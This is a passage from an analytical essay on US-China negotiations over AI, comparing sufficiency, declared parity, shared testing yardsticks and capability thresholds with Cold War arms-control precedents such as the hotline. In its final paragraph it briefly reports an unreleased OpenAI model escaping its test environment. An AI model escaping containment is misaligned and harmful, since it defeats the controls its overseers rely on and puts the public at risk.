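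China can also deter attacks by means other than AI. Its nuclear weapons would probably make Washington very cautious about a cyberattack that threatened China's survival. They are less useful against theft, espionage or small acts of sabotage, because a threat to respond with nuclear weapons would not be believable. China might therefore be able to deter the worst attacks but remain exposed to many others.

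Sufficiency has one advantage over parity in negotiations between unequal states. If both states want to lead, no agreement can satisfy both. But if the United States wants to lead and China wants only sufficient capability, an agreement can satisfy both, provided that the American lead does not leave China with too little. The 1972 limits on missile defence did something similar by protecting each side's ability to retaliate. A comparable deal on AI might restrict attacks on power grids or nuclear command systems without limiting general capability.

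A government can change its mind about how much is enough, however. In 1968, the CIA was puzzled that Soviet leaders kept building after they appeared to have enough. The United States would have similar trouble telling whether China had stopped because it was satisfied or had only paused.

### Declaring parity

Two governments can also agree to treat each other as equals without proving that they are. Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation to the first strategic arms talks, wrote that the delegation sought "both the reality and appearance of equality" (Nitze, in *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*). Appearances mattered at home as well as in Moscow. According to the *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, Kissinger's office expected critics to complain that the 1972 accord "ratifies not parity but Soviet superiority".

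Washington and Beijing have already taken a small step in this direction. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to build a relationship of "strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that in September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman placed the AI dialogue within this relationship and added "respect" to the list. Xinhua's Russian edition ends the list with the word for "equality" instead of "reciprocity". This could be a translator's choice, but equality concerns the two states' rank, whereas reciprocity means that each side gives what it gets.

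These phrases may have had little to do with AI. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Beijing was trying to extend the trade truce, gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. A government can use the language of equality to gain time without becoming more willing to accept limits.

Declared parity does not go out of date with the next model, so it is easier to maintain through long talks than a tied score. It could satisfy a Chinese government that wanted recognition above all, but not one that feared a freeze would leave it permanently behind, because calling the two countries equal does not change what a freeze would lock in. The declaration would also have to be believable, and in 2026 it might be, since Chinese models are fairly close to American ones. However, critics in both countries could easily object by pointing to the sevenfold gap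 in compute.

### Negotiating a yardstick

A third substitute is a common measure that both governments help design, as Britain and the United States did for cruisers in 1930. Before the November summit, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) likewise describes a plan to share testing methods. Sharing methods could be a first step towards a common measure, but two governments can use the same methods and still keep their results secret.

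A threshold would be easier to agree on than a ranking, because it can be set on one dangerous ability without weighing different skills against each other. For example, both governments could agree that a model needs extra safeguards if it can break into a defended company network without human help. Each could apply the rule to its own models even if it knew nothing about its rival's.

A threshold still affects the two sides unequally when they reach it at different times. A ban on building models above the level of Mythos Preview would have restricted American companies first, while a ban on publishing the weights of such models would have mainly restricted Chinese developers. Beijing and Washington would therefore argue about what the rule required once a model passed the threshold, and they could do so without first agreeing on the size of the gap.

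### Agreements that need no parity

Some agreements do not depend on the balance. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", in 1963, when the Soviet Union was far behind in missiles. In 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war. At the 1972 Moscow summit they signed rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. None of these agreements limited how many weapons either side could have, so the weaker side did not give up its chance to catch up.

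The United States and China have similar common interests in AI. Charles Ferguson is pessimistic about limits but thinks the two countries may cooperate to stop AI from starting a war by accident or helping terrorists. Niall Ferguson goes further and proposes that they use their "duopoly" on advanced AI to stop anyone else from getting models at the level of Mythos, as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb. That would suit both governments in principle, and there is a precedent, since the Soviet Union signed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in July 1968, before the arms talks began. But an AI version would probably require China to stop publishing the weights of its strongest models, which would be a much bigger concession for Beijing than agreeing to a hotline.

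The 2026 talks show that parity is not a condition for dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September, as part of their trade negotiations. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they agreed later that month to set up a channel for AI incidents, and that the White House said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. China agreed to all this while American officials were openly saying that it was behind. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the September summit as producing no major breakthroughs, and the talks did not test the pattern's main claim, which is about limits.

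Even an incident channel can affect what each side knows about the balance. If the definition of a serious incident covered an unreleased model escaping from its test environment, as one did at OpenAI in the summer, the United States would have to tell China that the model existed and something about what it could do. American negotiators who wanted to protect the country's secrets would have a reason to keep the definition narrow. Public statements before the November meeting also did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
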